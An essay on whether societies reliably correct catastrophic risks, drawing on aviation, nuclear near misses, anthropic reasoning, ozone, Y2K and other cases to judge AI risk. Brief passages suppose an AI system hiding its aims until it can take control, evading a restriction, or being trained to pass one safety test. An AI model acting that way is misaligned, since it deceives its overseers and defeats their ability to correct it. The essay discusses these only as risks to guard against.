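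Philosophers sometimes explain a practice with a pragmatic genealogy, a simplified story of how human needs would lead people to develop it. In *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*, Queloz counts explaining a practice's resilience among the method's more ambitious uses. This is clearly ambitious for AI safeguards, because everyone's need for protection from a dangerous system does not mean that anyone would provide it.

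### Six questions

*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis*, a pessimistic post on the online forum LessWrong, sets stricter conditions for an alarm about a threat to civilisation. The alarm must come early enough for people to act, be strong enough to make them accept the cost, and track how severe the threat is. It stops tracking severity when people learn to improve the measured result without reducing the danger, as a company might by training an AI system to pass one particular safety test.

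Even with good alarms, a society learns to prepare only if disasters happen often enough and are survivable. If they are too rare, people who prepare fall behind competitors who spend their resources on getting ahead, and if they are too severe, nobody is left to learn. Immune systems could evolve because infections are common and most are survivable.

These conditions, together with the limits on resilience, suggest six questions to ask about any process that is supposed to correct AI risk.

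1. What does the process keep in bounds? It should be the danger itself or something that rises and falls with it, unlike the severity of criminal sentences.
2. Who detects a departure? Some particular person or organisation has to receive the signal.
3. What moves them to act? They need an interest or a duty strong enough to outweigh the cost.
4. Do they have the power? If nobody can solve the problem alone, someone must be able to make the others cooperate.
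5. Do they act in time? The correction has to take effect before the damage becomes irreversible.
6. Does the loop work under the conditions AI creates? A process that handles familiar disturbances may fail against faster, larger or stranger ones.

The loop fails if any of the six questions has a bad answer. If we are 90 percent confident of a good answer to each question, and the answers are independent, the chance that all six are good is only 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Having several safeguards helps, since only one has to work. With two independent safeguards of this quality, the chance that at least one works is about 78 percent. Real safeguards are rarely independent, though, because a crisis that confuses a regulator will often confuse the courts as well.

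### What good answers look like: aviation

Aircraft accident investigation is one of the best corrective processes in any industry. It limits the accident rate, which is measurable and close to what passengers care about. International rules make prevention, not blame, the sole objective of an investigation, so people have less reason to hide their mistakes.

After a plane crash, investigators find faults by examining the wreckage and the flight recorders, which are built to survive. Near misses used to be harder to learn from. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks before, a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same accident on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which pilots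 from any airline could report such mistakes.

Nearly everyone in aviation has a reason to fix safety problems. Pilots risk their own lives, and after a crash airlines lose customers and manufacturers lose orders. American accident investigators can only make recommendations, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can order airlines to repair an aircraft type or stop flying it. Such an order is easy to carry out because every airliner in the air has to land within a day anyway.

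Even this process can be slow. In October 2018 a new Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board, after a faulty sensor caused its software to push the nose down repeatedly. The FAA told airlines how pilots should respond, and Boeing started work on a fix, but the planes kept flying. The FAA estimated after the crash that without a fix the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019 a second plane crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157, and regulators around the world grounded the model within days. The process took two disasters to correct the fault, which is tolerable only when society can survive the first one.

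Conditions in aviation also make it easier to learn from failures. Airlines operate tens of millions of flights a year, so rare faults show up. If one flight in 100,000 had a serious incident, 40 million flights would give investigators 400 cases. Airliner designs change slowly, so a lesson from one crash usually still applies years later. An aircraft also performs the same whether or not an inspector is watching. A chatbot that gives thousands of people bad medical advice might produce a similarly useful record, but a misaligned system would not if it hid its aims until it could take control.

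### The same standard for pessimists

Someone who predicts that society will fail also needs a mechanism. *The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* proposes one, which it applies to every civilisation, with or without AI. The author asks us to suppose that Cthulhu, a fictional monster sleeping in the Pacific, will wake in about 200 years and destroy humanity unless people coordinate and spend a large but affordable amount to stop him. Everyone has good evidence of this. The author thinks humanity would almost certainly still fail, for the following reasons:

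1. Preparing costs money now, while the benefit is distant.
2. Leaders, companies and countries that do not prepare can spend more on growth, weapons or popular programmes.
3. They outcompete those that do prepare.
4. The people willing to prepare therefore have less and less influence.

The paper calls this extinctive pressure, and says of those who understood the danger and acted that "being right was expensive and being wrong was free".

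This mechanism is real, and it resembles the one that spreads good pricing rules among firms. Suppose half of the world economy prepares for Cthulhu and grows by 2 percent a year, while the other half does not prepare and grows by 3 percent. After 200 years, the half that prepares has shrunk to about 12 percent of the economy, but it is 52 times richer than it was at the start. If stopping Cthulhu costs a fixed amount, the people willing to pay can afford it far more easily than before. Competition leads to disaster here only if protection gets more expensive as the economy grows or requires everyone's cooperation. Both might be true of AI, but the post does not establish either.

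One commenter argued that a richer civilisation can spend more on safety if safety gets a constant share of its resources. The author replied that competition would prevent the share from staying constant. In the example above, the amount available for safety still grows even though its share falls steadily.

The same commenter objected that the argument assumes nearly perfect competition between people who cannot plan, whereas real civilisations mix competition with organisation, which is how countries phased out CFCs. Unrelated goals also need not conflict. Preparing for pandemics, for example, leaves a country with fewer sick workers. The author agreed that things could easily turn out this way, but answered that a few dangers without good feedback would be enough for extinction.

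Others argued about whether competition between groups might favour caution. Tribes whose members cared only about private gain presumably died out, so the surviving groups should be better at protecting themselves. A critic replied that there are too few societies for selection to have much effect. Another commenter thought a few would be enough, because a society can learn from a neighbour's collapse. This seems right for local dangers, but a worldwide disaster would leave no neighbours to learn from it.

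Another exchange was about a comet heading for Earth. Countries that pay to deflect it also save those that pay nothing, and end up poorer than them. But one commenter pointed out that this is a game of chicken, because each country would like another to pay but would rather pay than be hit. If one country can deflect the comet alone, no central agency is necessary. Dangerous AI development is harder to stop, because one company giving it up doesn't prevent the disaster if a competitor carries on. The post's description of survival as a weakest-link problem fits AI development well.

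*The Lethal Reality Hypothesis* also offers a mathematical argument. With a 1 percent risk of extinction per century, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving 1,000 years, a 37 percent chance of surviving 10,000, and almost no chance of surviving 100,000. The multiplication is correct, but it assumes that the risk never falls. If the risk started at 1 percent and halved every century, the chance of ever going extinct would stay below 2 percent. A more technical version treats civilisation's health as a quantity that is repeatedly multiplied by random shocks, some of them enormous, until it reaches zero. The author admits that this seems to prove too much, since it would doom every species and organisation, and concludes only that collapse follows without sufficiently strong corrective mechanisms. Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether such mechanisms exist.

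The author's best counterargument to their own hypothesis is that almost any goal requires staying alive, so sufficiently intelligent people and institutions should come to protect their civilisation. If they do so soon enough, the hypothesis is false. The author doubts that they will, and gives the example of their own country, Ukraine. Before the Russian invasion, Ukrainians who wanted to prepare lost out to those who did not, and the author thinks only Russian incompetence saved the country. After the first attack failed, Ukraine reorganised itself around survival. On this account, competition weakened the country's defences, and the danger led Ukraine to restore them only after it had survived the first attack.

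Pessimists sometimes argue instead that they have looked for a safeguard and found none. Pettit gives a reason for caution. A pattern that serves nobody's interests may still be resilient for another reason, such as people thinking it is morally right. A failed search is stronger evidence that no safeguard exists if the search was likely to find one. Suppose we are initially 50 percent confident that a safeguard exists. If our search would have found it 80 percent of the time, finding nothing should lower our confidence to about 17 percent. If the search would have found it only 20 percent of the time, our confidence should fall only to about 44 percent. A regulator's power to recall a product is written in public law, so a careful search should find it. Voters' willingness to turn against an industry is much harder to detect before the industry has given them a reason. But even a poor search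 that finds nothing lowers the estimate a little, so optimists cannot count undiscovered safeguards as evidence for their view.

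## What past survival does and does not show

The usual argument that society will correct AI risk starts from the dangers societies have already survived, but survival can have different causes. A village may have stood safely under a steep mountainside for eighty years because the slope rarely sheds snow, because a forester maintains the snow fences, or because every avalanche has happened to turn into the next valley.

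A record of survival fits three explanations: the danger was small, something corrected it, or the survivors were lucky. They were lucky if the outcome depended on something that nobody had arranged for protection and that could easily have gone the other way. Only the second explanation supports the claim that society will correct AI risk by itself.

### Eighty years without nuclear war

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Suppose the chance of nuclear war is the same every year, p, and the years are independent. The chance of 80 years without one is then (1 − p)⁸⁰. This falls to 5 percent when p is about 3.7 percent, so the record rules out any higher p with 95 percent confidence. This is little reassurance, because at 3.7 percent a year the chance of getting through the next 80 years without a nuclear war would be only 5 percent.

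The record also does little to distinguish between more moderate estimates. If the yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.1 percent, the probability of 80 years without one is 0.92. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the probability is 0.45. The record therefore favours the lower estimate by only about two to one. Over the next century, the chance of nuclear war would be about 10 percent under the lower estimate and 63 percent under the higher one.

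Even with a precise estimate of the yearly risk, we would not know why it was low. The yearly risk is roughly the chance of a crisis multiplied by the chance that a crisis ends in war, and different combinations of the two can give the same yearly risk. The numbers below are invented.

| Explanation | Yearly chance of a crisis | Chance a crisis ends in war | Yearly risk | Chance of 80 years without war |
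|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small danger | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Correction | 20% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.92 |
| Luck | 20% | 5% | 1% | 0.45 |

Survival alone cannot separate small danger from correction. Suppose historians discover that there were 16 crises in those 80 years. That practically rules out small danger, under which we would expect about one crisis every 500 years. But the chance of surviving 16 crises is 0.92 with correction and 0.44 with luck, so surviving them favors correction over luck by only about two to one. Reaching twenty to one would take about 65 crises without a war. To tell correction from luck without waiting for that many, we have to look at what happened during the crises we have had.

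### Disasters that leave no observers

Some disasters would have left no observers or no record, so the evidence that remains may be distorted. This distortion is called a selection effect, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to estimate its size in *Anthropic Shadow*.

In their simplest example, a planet has a 50 percent chance of an enormous volcanic eruption in some period, and its intelligent life has a 10 percent chance of surviving one. Imagine 1,000 such planets. On 500 there is no eruption, and 50 of the other 500 come through theirs. That leaves 550 planets with observers, of which 50, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. Observers who took one in eleven as the true risk would be too low by a factor of 5.5. If P is the true chance of the event and Q the chance of surviving it, the factor is

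(1 − P + PQ) / Q,

which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. If an event would certainly have killed everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude, an estimate of its probability based on the historical record deserves no trust at all. They call the part of the past that we could not have observed the anthropic shadow. For example, geologists could never find the crater of a 100-kilometre asteroid that struck within the last million years, however common such asteroids are. Astronomers can get round this by counting the asteroids directly.

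For nuclear war, the correction would be slight, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. A yearly risk of 1 percent gives a 55 percent chance of at least one war in 80 years. If the chance of a war leaving survivors (Q) is 0.9, the correction factor is only 1.05.

In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), the philosopher Teruji Thomas argues that no correction is necessary, because long survival is itself evidence that deadly events are rare, and believers in the shadow leave this evidence out. Extending the volcano example to eleven periods shows how this works. Suppose the chance of an eruption in each period is either one in two or one in eleven, and geologists find exactly one eruption.

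- The chance of surviving all eleven periods is about 0.39 at the lower risk and 0.0014 at the higher. Survival therefore favours the lower risk by about 280 to one.
- Among the planets that do survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times more common at the higher risk. This is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues noticed.
- Together, these favour the lower risk by about 72 to one, which is exactly what we would get if eruptions were harmless.

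Thomas also imagines two observers, Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, who study the same history of eruptions on Earth. If an eruption had ended life on Earth, Jill could have recorded it, but Jack would not have existed. Both know that no such eruption happened. If Jill may conclude that such eruptions are rare, it is hard to see why Jack may not.

The dispute is about whether we should treat our existence as a discovery or as something fixed before we look. Thomas compares two studies of a Mediterranean diet. A researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on the diet learns nothing from the fact that none of them had a fatal heart attack by the age of 100. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them reached 100, he would have learned a great deal. People who believe in the anthropic shadow think we resemble the centenarians. Thomas admits that philosophers disagree about what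 to infer from the fact that one exists, and that some of their theories conflict with his premise. But those theories would also change how we should reason about an ordinary coin toss whenever its result affects how many people there will be, which is a good reason to side with Thomas.

If he is right, optimists can treat the record of survival as evidence that the risk was low, but they still need another reason to think that correction kept it low.

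### Natural dangers and new ones

In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the survival of *Homo sapiens* for at least 200,000 years to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from all natural causes together, including causes nobody has thought of. If the yearly extinction rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At a rate of 1 in 87,000 a year, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would be one in ten, so the natural risk is probably lower than that rate. At 1 in 14,000 a year, the chance would be one in a million, so the risk is almost certainly lower than that. If we count from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, the rate that gives a one in ten chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000 a year.

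Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested how much the selection effect could matter. Suppose species like ours usually died out within 1,000 years but needed about a million years to develop science. Nearly all would die out before developing it. The few that succeeded would have done so unusually fast, typically within about 1,000 years, so their scientists would look back on a much shorter past than ours do. In this model, where science arrives by a single chance step, the bias never changes the bounds by more than a factor of two.

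The bounds fail only if science almost never develops early, for example because it always takes 200,000 years. The paper calls this implausible because people in parts of Africa were already making art and advanced tools 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before such behaviour became widespread in Europe and western Asia. The bounds also fit evidence that the selection effect hardly influences, such as the extinction rates of other mammals and the 1.7 million years for which *Homo erectus* survived. Thomas thinks the test was unnecessary, because we recover the original figures once we also count the fact that humans became observers as evidence. Both sides therefore reach nearly the same bound.

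This bound covers only dangers that have stayed constant or shrunk since our ancestors faced them, so it doesn't apply to new technologies such as nuclear weapons and AI. If a danger is three years old and has caused no disaster, that record rules out only a yearly risk above 63 percent. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use nuclear war to show how different new dangers can be. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If just one nuclear war in a thousand caused human extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone was more than four times their most cautious bound.

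The bound also gives little support to self-correction, even for natural dangers, because nobody was preventing asteroid impacts 100,000 years ago. *Extinction of the human species* points out that to cause extinction, a catastrophe would have to eliminate people in every environment they inhabit. Living in so many places protected our ancestors from local disasters without anyone having to notice or respond to them. It would protect us much less from something that can reach every place at once.

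### Safeguards and luck in the nuclear age

We know that the danger from nuclear weapons was not always small. In October 1962, the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, and blockaded the island. On October 25, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a bear on the fence, thinking it was an intruder. This wrongly set off the alarm for war at an airfield in Wisconsin. Pilots ran to their aircraft, and an official had to drive onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators reported a missile on its way from Cuba, because somebody had inserted a training tape just as a satellite appeared. They discovered the mistake only after the expected explosion did not happen.

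According to Nautilus's account of the most famous incident, the American navy dropped depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to signal it to surface. Two of the submarine's senior officers thought this was a full attack and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at an American aircraft carrier. A third, Vasili Arkhipov, refused, and the submarine surfaced. Dean Acheson, a former secretary of state who advised Kennedy at the time, said it was "plain dumb luck" that the crisis ended without a nuclear explosion.

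In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles in flight. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles and told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had triggered the alarm.

To tell a safeguard from luck, we can ask what stopped the disaster, whether anybody had put it there for that purpose, and whether it would still have worked if small details had been different. By this test, Petrov's case is mixed. The Soviet military had deliberately placed a person between the satellites and the decision to launch, and his superiors might also have had doubts. But Petrov thought that his colleagues, who had purely military training, might have reported an attack. On B-59, the need for officers to agree was a safeguard, but Arkhipov was the chief of staff of the submarine's brigade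 and happened to be travelling on that boat. Nobody had designed anything to catch the training tape.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan used many such incidents, collected from formerly classified archives, to compare two theories of accidents. According to high reliability theory, a disciplined organisation with good training and plenty of backups can make serious accidents extremely rare. According to normal accident theory, small failures in a complicated system will sooner or later combine in a way nobody foresaw. Nuclear weapons should be a favourable case for high reliability theory, because the military spent lavishly on controlling them and everyone involved wanted to avoid an accident. Sagan still found many close calls, and concluded that luck had played a large part in keeping them from becoming disasters.

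A defender of high reliability can reply that this is how a good system works, since something stopped the accident in every case. That is fair for some of the cases. In 1980 a repairman at a missile silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a socket, which fell about 70 feet and pierced the missile's fuel tank. The missile later exploded and threw its nine-megaton warhead out of the silo. The warhead did not detonate, and its final arming mechanisms had not been activated. In The American Scholar's *On the Brink*, Sagan describes how this and other accidents led to safer fuel, less sensitive explosives and devices that prevent a dropped or burning warhead from going off. But these changes did not happen by themselves, since engineers at Sandia National Laboratories had to push for the new devices, often against opposition in the Air Force.

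Sagan also warns that adding safeguards can make people careless. In 2007 a crew flew six nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana without knowing they were nuclear, because everyone assumed someone else had checked them. If two inspectors work independently and each misses 10 percent of faults, only 1 percent get past both. If each relies on the other and misses half, 25 percent get past both, which is more than the 10 percent that one careful inspector would miss.

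The optimist's best candidate for a mechanism is fear. As a crisis gets more dangerous, leaders become more frightened and look for a way out, as Kennedy and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did. Afterwards, their governments set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow. This negative feedback makes a deliberate nuclear war less likely, but how much less is disputed. *How to think about nuclear crises* (2019) describes a split between scholars who consider such crises very dangerous and others who think the threat of nuclear use is generally remote. Hatfield, in *Luck in war*, contrasts the views of two US defence secretaries. Robert McNamara, who served under Kennedy and is the better witness to the crisis because he was there, said that "we lucked out". Donald Rumsfeld, who held the post later, credited resolve and courage for victory in the Cold War.

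Fear does not prevent every accident, and leaders may not always feel it. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) challenges the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically frighten leaders into restraint. Pelopidas studied how the French understood the Cuban crisis, then and later, and found that some sources of overconfidence about controlling nuclear weapons were particularly acute in the French case. If he is right, near misses do not reliably make leaders more cautious, because those who believe the last crisis was under control have less reason to fear the next one.

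### Near misses as reassurance

Psychologists and management researchers have found similar overconfidence in ordinary people. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argued that when chance helps avert a failure, managers count the event as a success and so feel safer afterwards. In one experiment, participants controlled a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a storm might damage it. Those who learned that the rover had been lucky in earlier storms were more willing to drive, although the odds of damage were the same.

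Robin Dillon, Catherine Tinsley and Matthew Cronin later found this effect with floods and hurricanes. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011), both the general public and professional risk experts took fewer precautions against the next disaster after narrowly escaping one.

How people respond to a near miss depends a lot on how they describe it. Suppose a mudslide stops short of a house because trees happen to be in the way. The owner may remember a disaster that was avoided, or one that almost happened. Dillon, in *Close encounters*, calls the first a resilient near miss and the second a vulnerable one, and reports that people who see it as vulnerable are more likely to prepare. But AIHA's *Interpreting near misses* reports that even people who see it as vulnerable take no more precautions than those who have had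 no near miss. If so, seeing it that way only keeps people from becoming less cautious.

When a lucky escape makes people less careful, it creates positive feedback, because each escape makes the next accident more likely. In *Lessons learned in blood*, Tinsley (2023) says that near misses precede most man-made disasters and that organisations often fail to learn from them. Tinsley sometimes blames leaders for this failure, but also blames more basic psychology. An AI company might make the same mistake if it discovered by chance that one of its systems had evaded a restriction and took this as proof that its monitoring works.

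The effect is not universal, though. In 1996, Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina after many people had evacuated. Researchers found that this false alarm played only a minor role in people's decisions about leaving when Hurricane Fran approached later that year. Feeling safer can also be justified. Chance had saved the participants in these experiments, so they were wrong to feel reassured, but a town whose flood wall has just held back a record flood has good evidence that the wall works.

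### When a track record is enough

An optimist may object that this demands too much, since we often make good forecasts without knowing a mechanism. An actuary can predict closely how many of a million forty-year-olds will die next year without knowing what will kill any of them. Cohen similarly argued that we can have evidence for a functional explanation before we know its mechanism. Humanity's record is also long and varied. If we had survived only epidemics, we might suspect that epidemics are easy to survive. But we have also survived famines, wars, great fires and poisonous products. This suggests that people have some general ability to deal with trouble, and we can expect it to continue even if nobody can say exactly how it works.

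This is the best argument for trusting the record, and it succeeds in the right conditions. The actuary's forecast is reliable because she has an enormous number of cases, next year's forty-year-olds will be much like last year's, and somebody records every death. Her tables can be badly wrong when a new disease arrives.

The record of surviving global dangers is much worse in each respect. If most of the risk of nuclear war came from two crises, 80 years without such a war are closer to two trials than to 80. Surviving two crises rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only a risk above 78 percent per crisis. The records of failure are also incomplete, because some societies collapsed without leaving written accounts and governments hide close calls. The public did not learn about Petrov until the 1990s, or about Arkhipov's refusal until later still, so a count of near misses made in 1985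 would have been too low.

The biggest problem with applying this record to AI is that AI may be unlike the dangers societies have handled. Suppose we are 90 percent confident that it is like them, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent if it is and 10 percent if it isn't. The overall risk is then about 1.1 percent, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility that AI is different. A thousand more examples of epidemics and fires that societies survived might bring the 0.1 percent close to zero, but the overall risk would hardly change if we were still just as unsure whether AI is different.

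More useful evidence would come from dangers that share AI's unusual features, especially opponents that can anticipate what people will do and plan around it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention that our lineage probably drove some other human species to extinction. Neanderthals had survived ice ages and predators for hundreds of thousands of years before modern humans spread across Europe, so their track record would have seemed excellent. This is only one case, and researchers still disagree about why Neanderthals disappeared, but it resembles the danger from a misaligned AI more closely than an epidemic does.

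## Dangers that societies corrected and dangers they did not

Individual cases can help explain why a society survived, which a long record of survival cannot do. In these cases, we often know who noticed a danger, when they noticed it and what they did next. Some cases support the optimists, because people worked hard to prevent disasters that forecasters had expected them to ignore.

### Sleepwalk bias and Adams's law

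In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, Schubert (2016) argued that forecasters often underestimate how much people will do to avoid a disaster, an error he calls sleepwalk bias. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a bloody revolution, and predictions of resource shortages and of chaos from the year-2000 computer fault. He thinks most or all of these disasters could have happened if people had not acted with determination and ingenuity.

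Schubert suggests two causes. Extending a trend is easier than working out how people will respond to it, and people often fail to distinguish predictions from warnings. A doctor who tells a heavy drinker "this will kill you" may mean that it will unless he stops. If he stops and lives, her warning may still have been right even though what she predicted didn't happen.

Scott Adams, the creator of *Dilbert*, made the stronger claim that humanity finds a way to avoid every slow-moving disaster it can see coming. He called this the law of slow-moving disasters, and his examples were famine, nuclear war, the end of oil and the American national debt. Schubert points out that Adams is predicting the overall outcome, whereas sleepwalk bias is only one consideration, which others may outweigh. People might underestimate how much society will respond to AI risk and still be too optimistic about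 AI for other reasons.

One foreseen disaster that people failed to avoid would refute Adams's law but not Schubert's claim. The law is also hard to test because it sets no deadline. For example, whether people have avoided disaster from smoking depends on the place and the year we consider. About 42 percent of American adults smoked in 1965 and fewer than 15 percent do now, but tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide.

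Schubert thinks sleepwalking is more likely under five conditions:

1. The disaster arrives too fast for people to react.
2. It is unclear whether it will happen, or the people who could act cannot easily observe it. He suggests that this might apply to AI with general intelligence.
3. People can observe it, but it is not vivid enough to override more immediate concerns, especially for voters.
4. Conflict or free-riding gets in the way.
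5. The problem is technically harder than people first thought.

He also guesses that people expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking for every danger, although the real amount varies a lot. If so, they are too pessimistic about dangers that meet none of these conditions and too optimistic about dangers that meet most of them.

### Three dangers that people corrected

The ozone layer shields life from the sun's ultraviolet radiation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy it. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible. Every country has since joined. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that nearly 99 percent of the banned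 substances have been phased out. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, the layer over Antarctica should return to its 1980 state by around 2066.

The treaty does well on nearly all of the six questions. It limits the chemicals that cause the damage, and scientists can measure those chemicals in the air. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell substitutes. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The loop has also worked in practice. In 2018 scientists reported that somebody was again producing CFC-11, a banned gas. Researchers traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions soon fell.

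The correction is slow, though, and a single year is weak evidence of its progress. NOAA (2026), the American atmospheric agency, reported that this year's ozone hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusual weather was the cause, and the hole could have been one to two million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. To separate recovery from weather, *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) compared observed changes at different heights and times of year with the pattern that falling chemical levels should produce. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, and Down To Earth reports that this use rose by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024. Leaks from this use could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years.

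Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. The programmer Bob Bemer warned about this fault in 1971, but most organisations left the repairs until the late 1990s. Estimates of the worldwide cost ran to hundreds of billions of dollars. Few serious failures followed, but in Sheffield, England, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and gave more than 150 of them wrong results from a test for Down's syndrome.

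Sceptics think the danger was always small, because countries that spent much less, such as Italy, also had few failures. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that American suppliers had already fixed. Both explanations are probably partly right. In any case, the conditions for correction were very good. Everyone knew the exact deadline, a company could test a system by setting its clock forward, and a company that did nothing risked its own business.

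Metal scarcity is the best example of a danger that was corrected without special effort. In 1980 the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who expected population growth to exhaust resources, accepted a bet with the economist Julian Simon. Ehrlich chose $200 worth each of copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. Simon would pay Ehrlich any rise in their total price over ten years, after adjusting for inflation, and Ehrlich would pay Simon any fall. All five metals became cheaper, and Ehrlich paid Simon $576.07.

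The mechanism Simon relied on is real. When copper becomes scarce its price rises, so miners dig more of it and manufacturers use less, even if none of them worries about the future of civilisation. But the bet is weak evidence for it. Metal prices were high in 1980, and the price of tin later fell partly because the international body that had propped it up ran out of money in 1985. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich would have won in most ten-year periods over the previous century. Even then, he would not have shown that the world was running out of metal, because rising prices are part of how the mechanism works.

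### Three dangers that people corrected late or not at all

Fishermen off Newfoundland caught about 800,000 tonnes of cod in 1968. From 1977, Canada controlled most of the fishing grounds, so one government had the power to protect the stock. Its scientists estimated the number of cod partly from how much trawlers caught per hour. But as the cod declined, the survivors gathered in dense shoals, which the trawlers found with sonar. If half the fish remain and occupy half the area, a trawler in the shoal catches as many per hour as before.

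Inshore fishermen saw their catches shrink, and in 1986 biologists working for them reported that the government was overestimating the stock. Government scientists later revised their figures and advised a catch limit of 125,000 tonnes for 1989. Ministers feared for jobs and allowed 235,000. By the time they closed the fishery in 1992, the stock had fallen to about 1 percent of its earlier size, and about 30,000 people lost their work. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024. The government had enough power to limit fishing, but its information was poor at first, and when it received better information, it had stronger reasons to ignore the advice than to follow it.

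Leaded petrol lasted even longer. In the 1920s oil companies began adding lead to petrol to make engines run smoothly. At a government conference in 1925 the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the exhaust would slowly poison the public. For the next forty years, companies with an interest in selling lead paid for most of the research. The United States began reducing the lead in its petrol in the 1970s. This happened partly by accident, because lead ruins the catalytic converters that American car makers needed to meet new smog rules. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

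Climate change meets Schubert's third and fourth conditions. In 1988 the climate scientist James Hansen told the US Senate that global warming had begun. Carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels then rose from about 22 billion tonnes in 1990 to about 38 billion in 2025. Scientists have detected the warming well, but a country that cuts its emissions pays the whole cost and gets only a small share of the benefit. Society has corrected course somewhat, but late and still too weakly to stop the warming. Solar power became about 90 percent cheaper during the 2010s, and forecasts of warming by 2100 are lower than a decade ago.

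### What separates the two groups

A quick response is not what distinguishes the successes.

| Danger | Early public warning | Main correction began | Gap | Harm in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-2000 fault | 1971 | about 1996 | 25 years | Almost none |
| Ozone depletion | 1974 | 1987 | 13 years | A thinner ozone layer for decades |
| Newfoundland cod | 1986 | 1992 | 6 years | Collapse of the stock |
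| Leaded petrol | 1925 | about 1975 | 50 years | Lead exposure for generations of children |
| Climate change | 1988 | Still incomplete | 38 years so far | Continued warming |

Cod had the shortest gap between warning and response, but six years was too long for a collapsing stock, and the outcome was one of the worst. The 25-year gap for the Y2K bug did little harm because most of the faulty programs would work until 2000. The outcome depends on whether people respond before the damage becomes hard to reverse.

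In the successful cases, cheap substitutes or repairs were also available, and the people who could act either lost money by waiting or were few enough to make an agreement. The cod fishery and climate change had neither advantage. Advanced AI resembles CFCs in that a few companies make most of it, but it is more like fossil fuels in that businesses across much of the economy want it and nobody has a harmless substitute ready.

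These patterns are plausible, but six hand-picked cases cannot establish them. Suppose we compare three successes and three failures on features unrelated to the outcome, and each case has a 50 percent chance of having each feature. The chance that a given feature perfectly separates the successes from the failures, in one direction or the other, is 2/64, or about 3 percent. With 20 such features, the chance that at least one does so is about 47 percent. Someone who already knows the outcomes and checks enough features can therefore easily mistake a coincidence for a lesson.

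Famous cases are also an unrepresentative sample. They leave out dangers that engineers fixed quickly, which few people remember, and dangers that no one has recognised. A commenter on Schubert's post suggested gathering a representative sample of predictions and warnings and checking how they turned out, but noted that this would be hard. That check would be the right test of sleepwalk bias. For example, if forecasters gave each of 100 disasters a 30 percent chance and only 10 happened, they were too pessimistic. Schubert offers no such count, so his claim remains a reasonable guess.

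### Software flaws in 2026

Corrected and uncorrected dangers are easier to count in software security, because people record thousands of flaws and fixes. In 2026, AI systems began finding flaws much faster, which put unusual strain on the process from discovery to repair.

In one case, society corrected a danger within a day of its disclosure. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that could resist quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. On July 28 Anthropic published an attack that effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. One of the company's AI models, working with a researcher, found the attack in 60 hours at a cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. The standards process existed to expose such weaknesses, and nobody was using HAWK yet, so it was easy to withdraw.

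PHP was a harder case because about 70 percent of websites use this programming language. On October 21 its developers released emergency fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from that day of websites going offline as a precaution. *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (InfoQ, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes, and that website operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known of the problem for two years.

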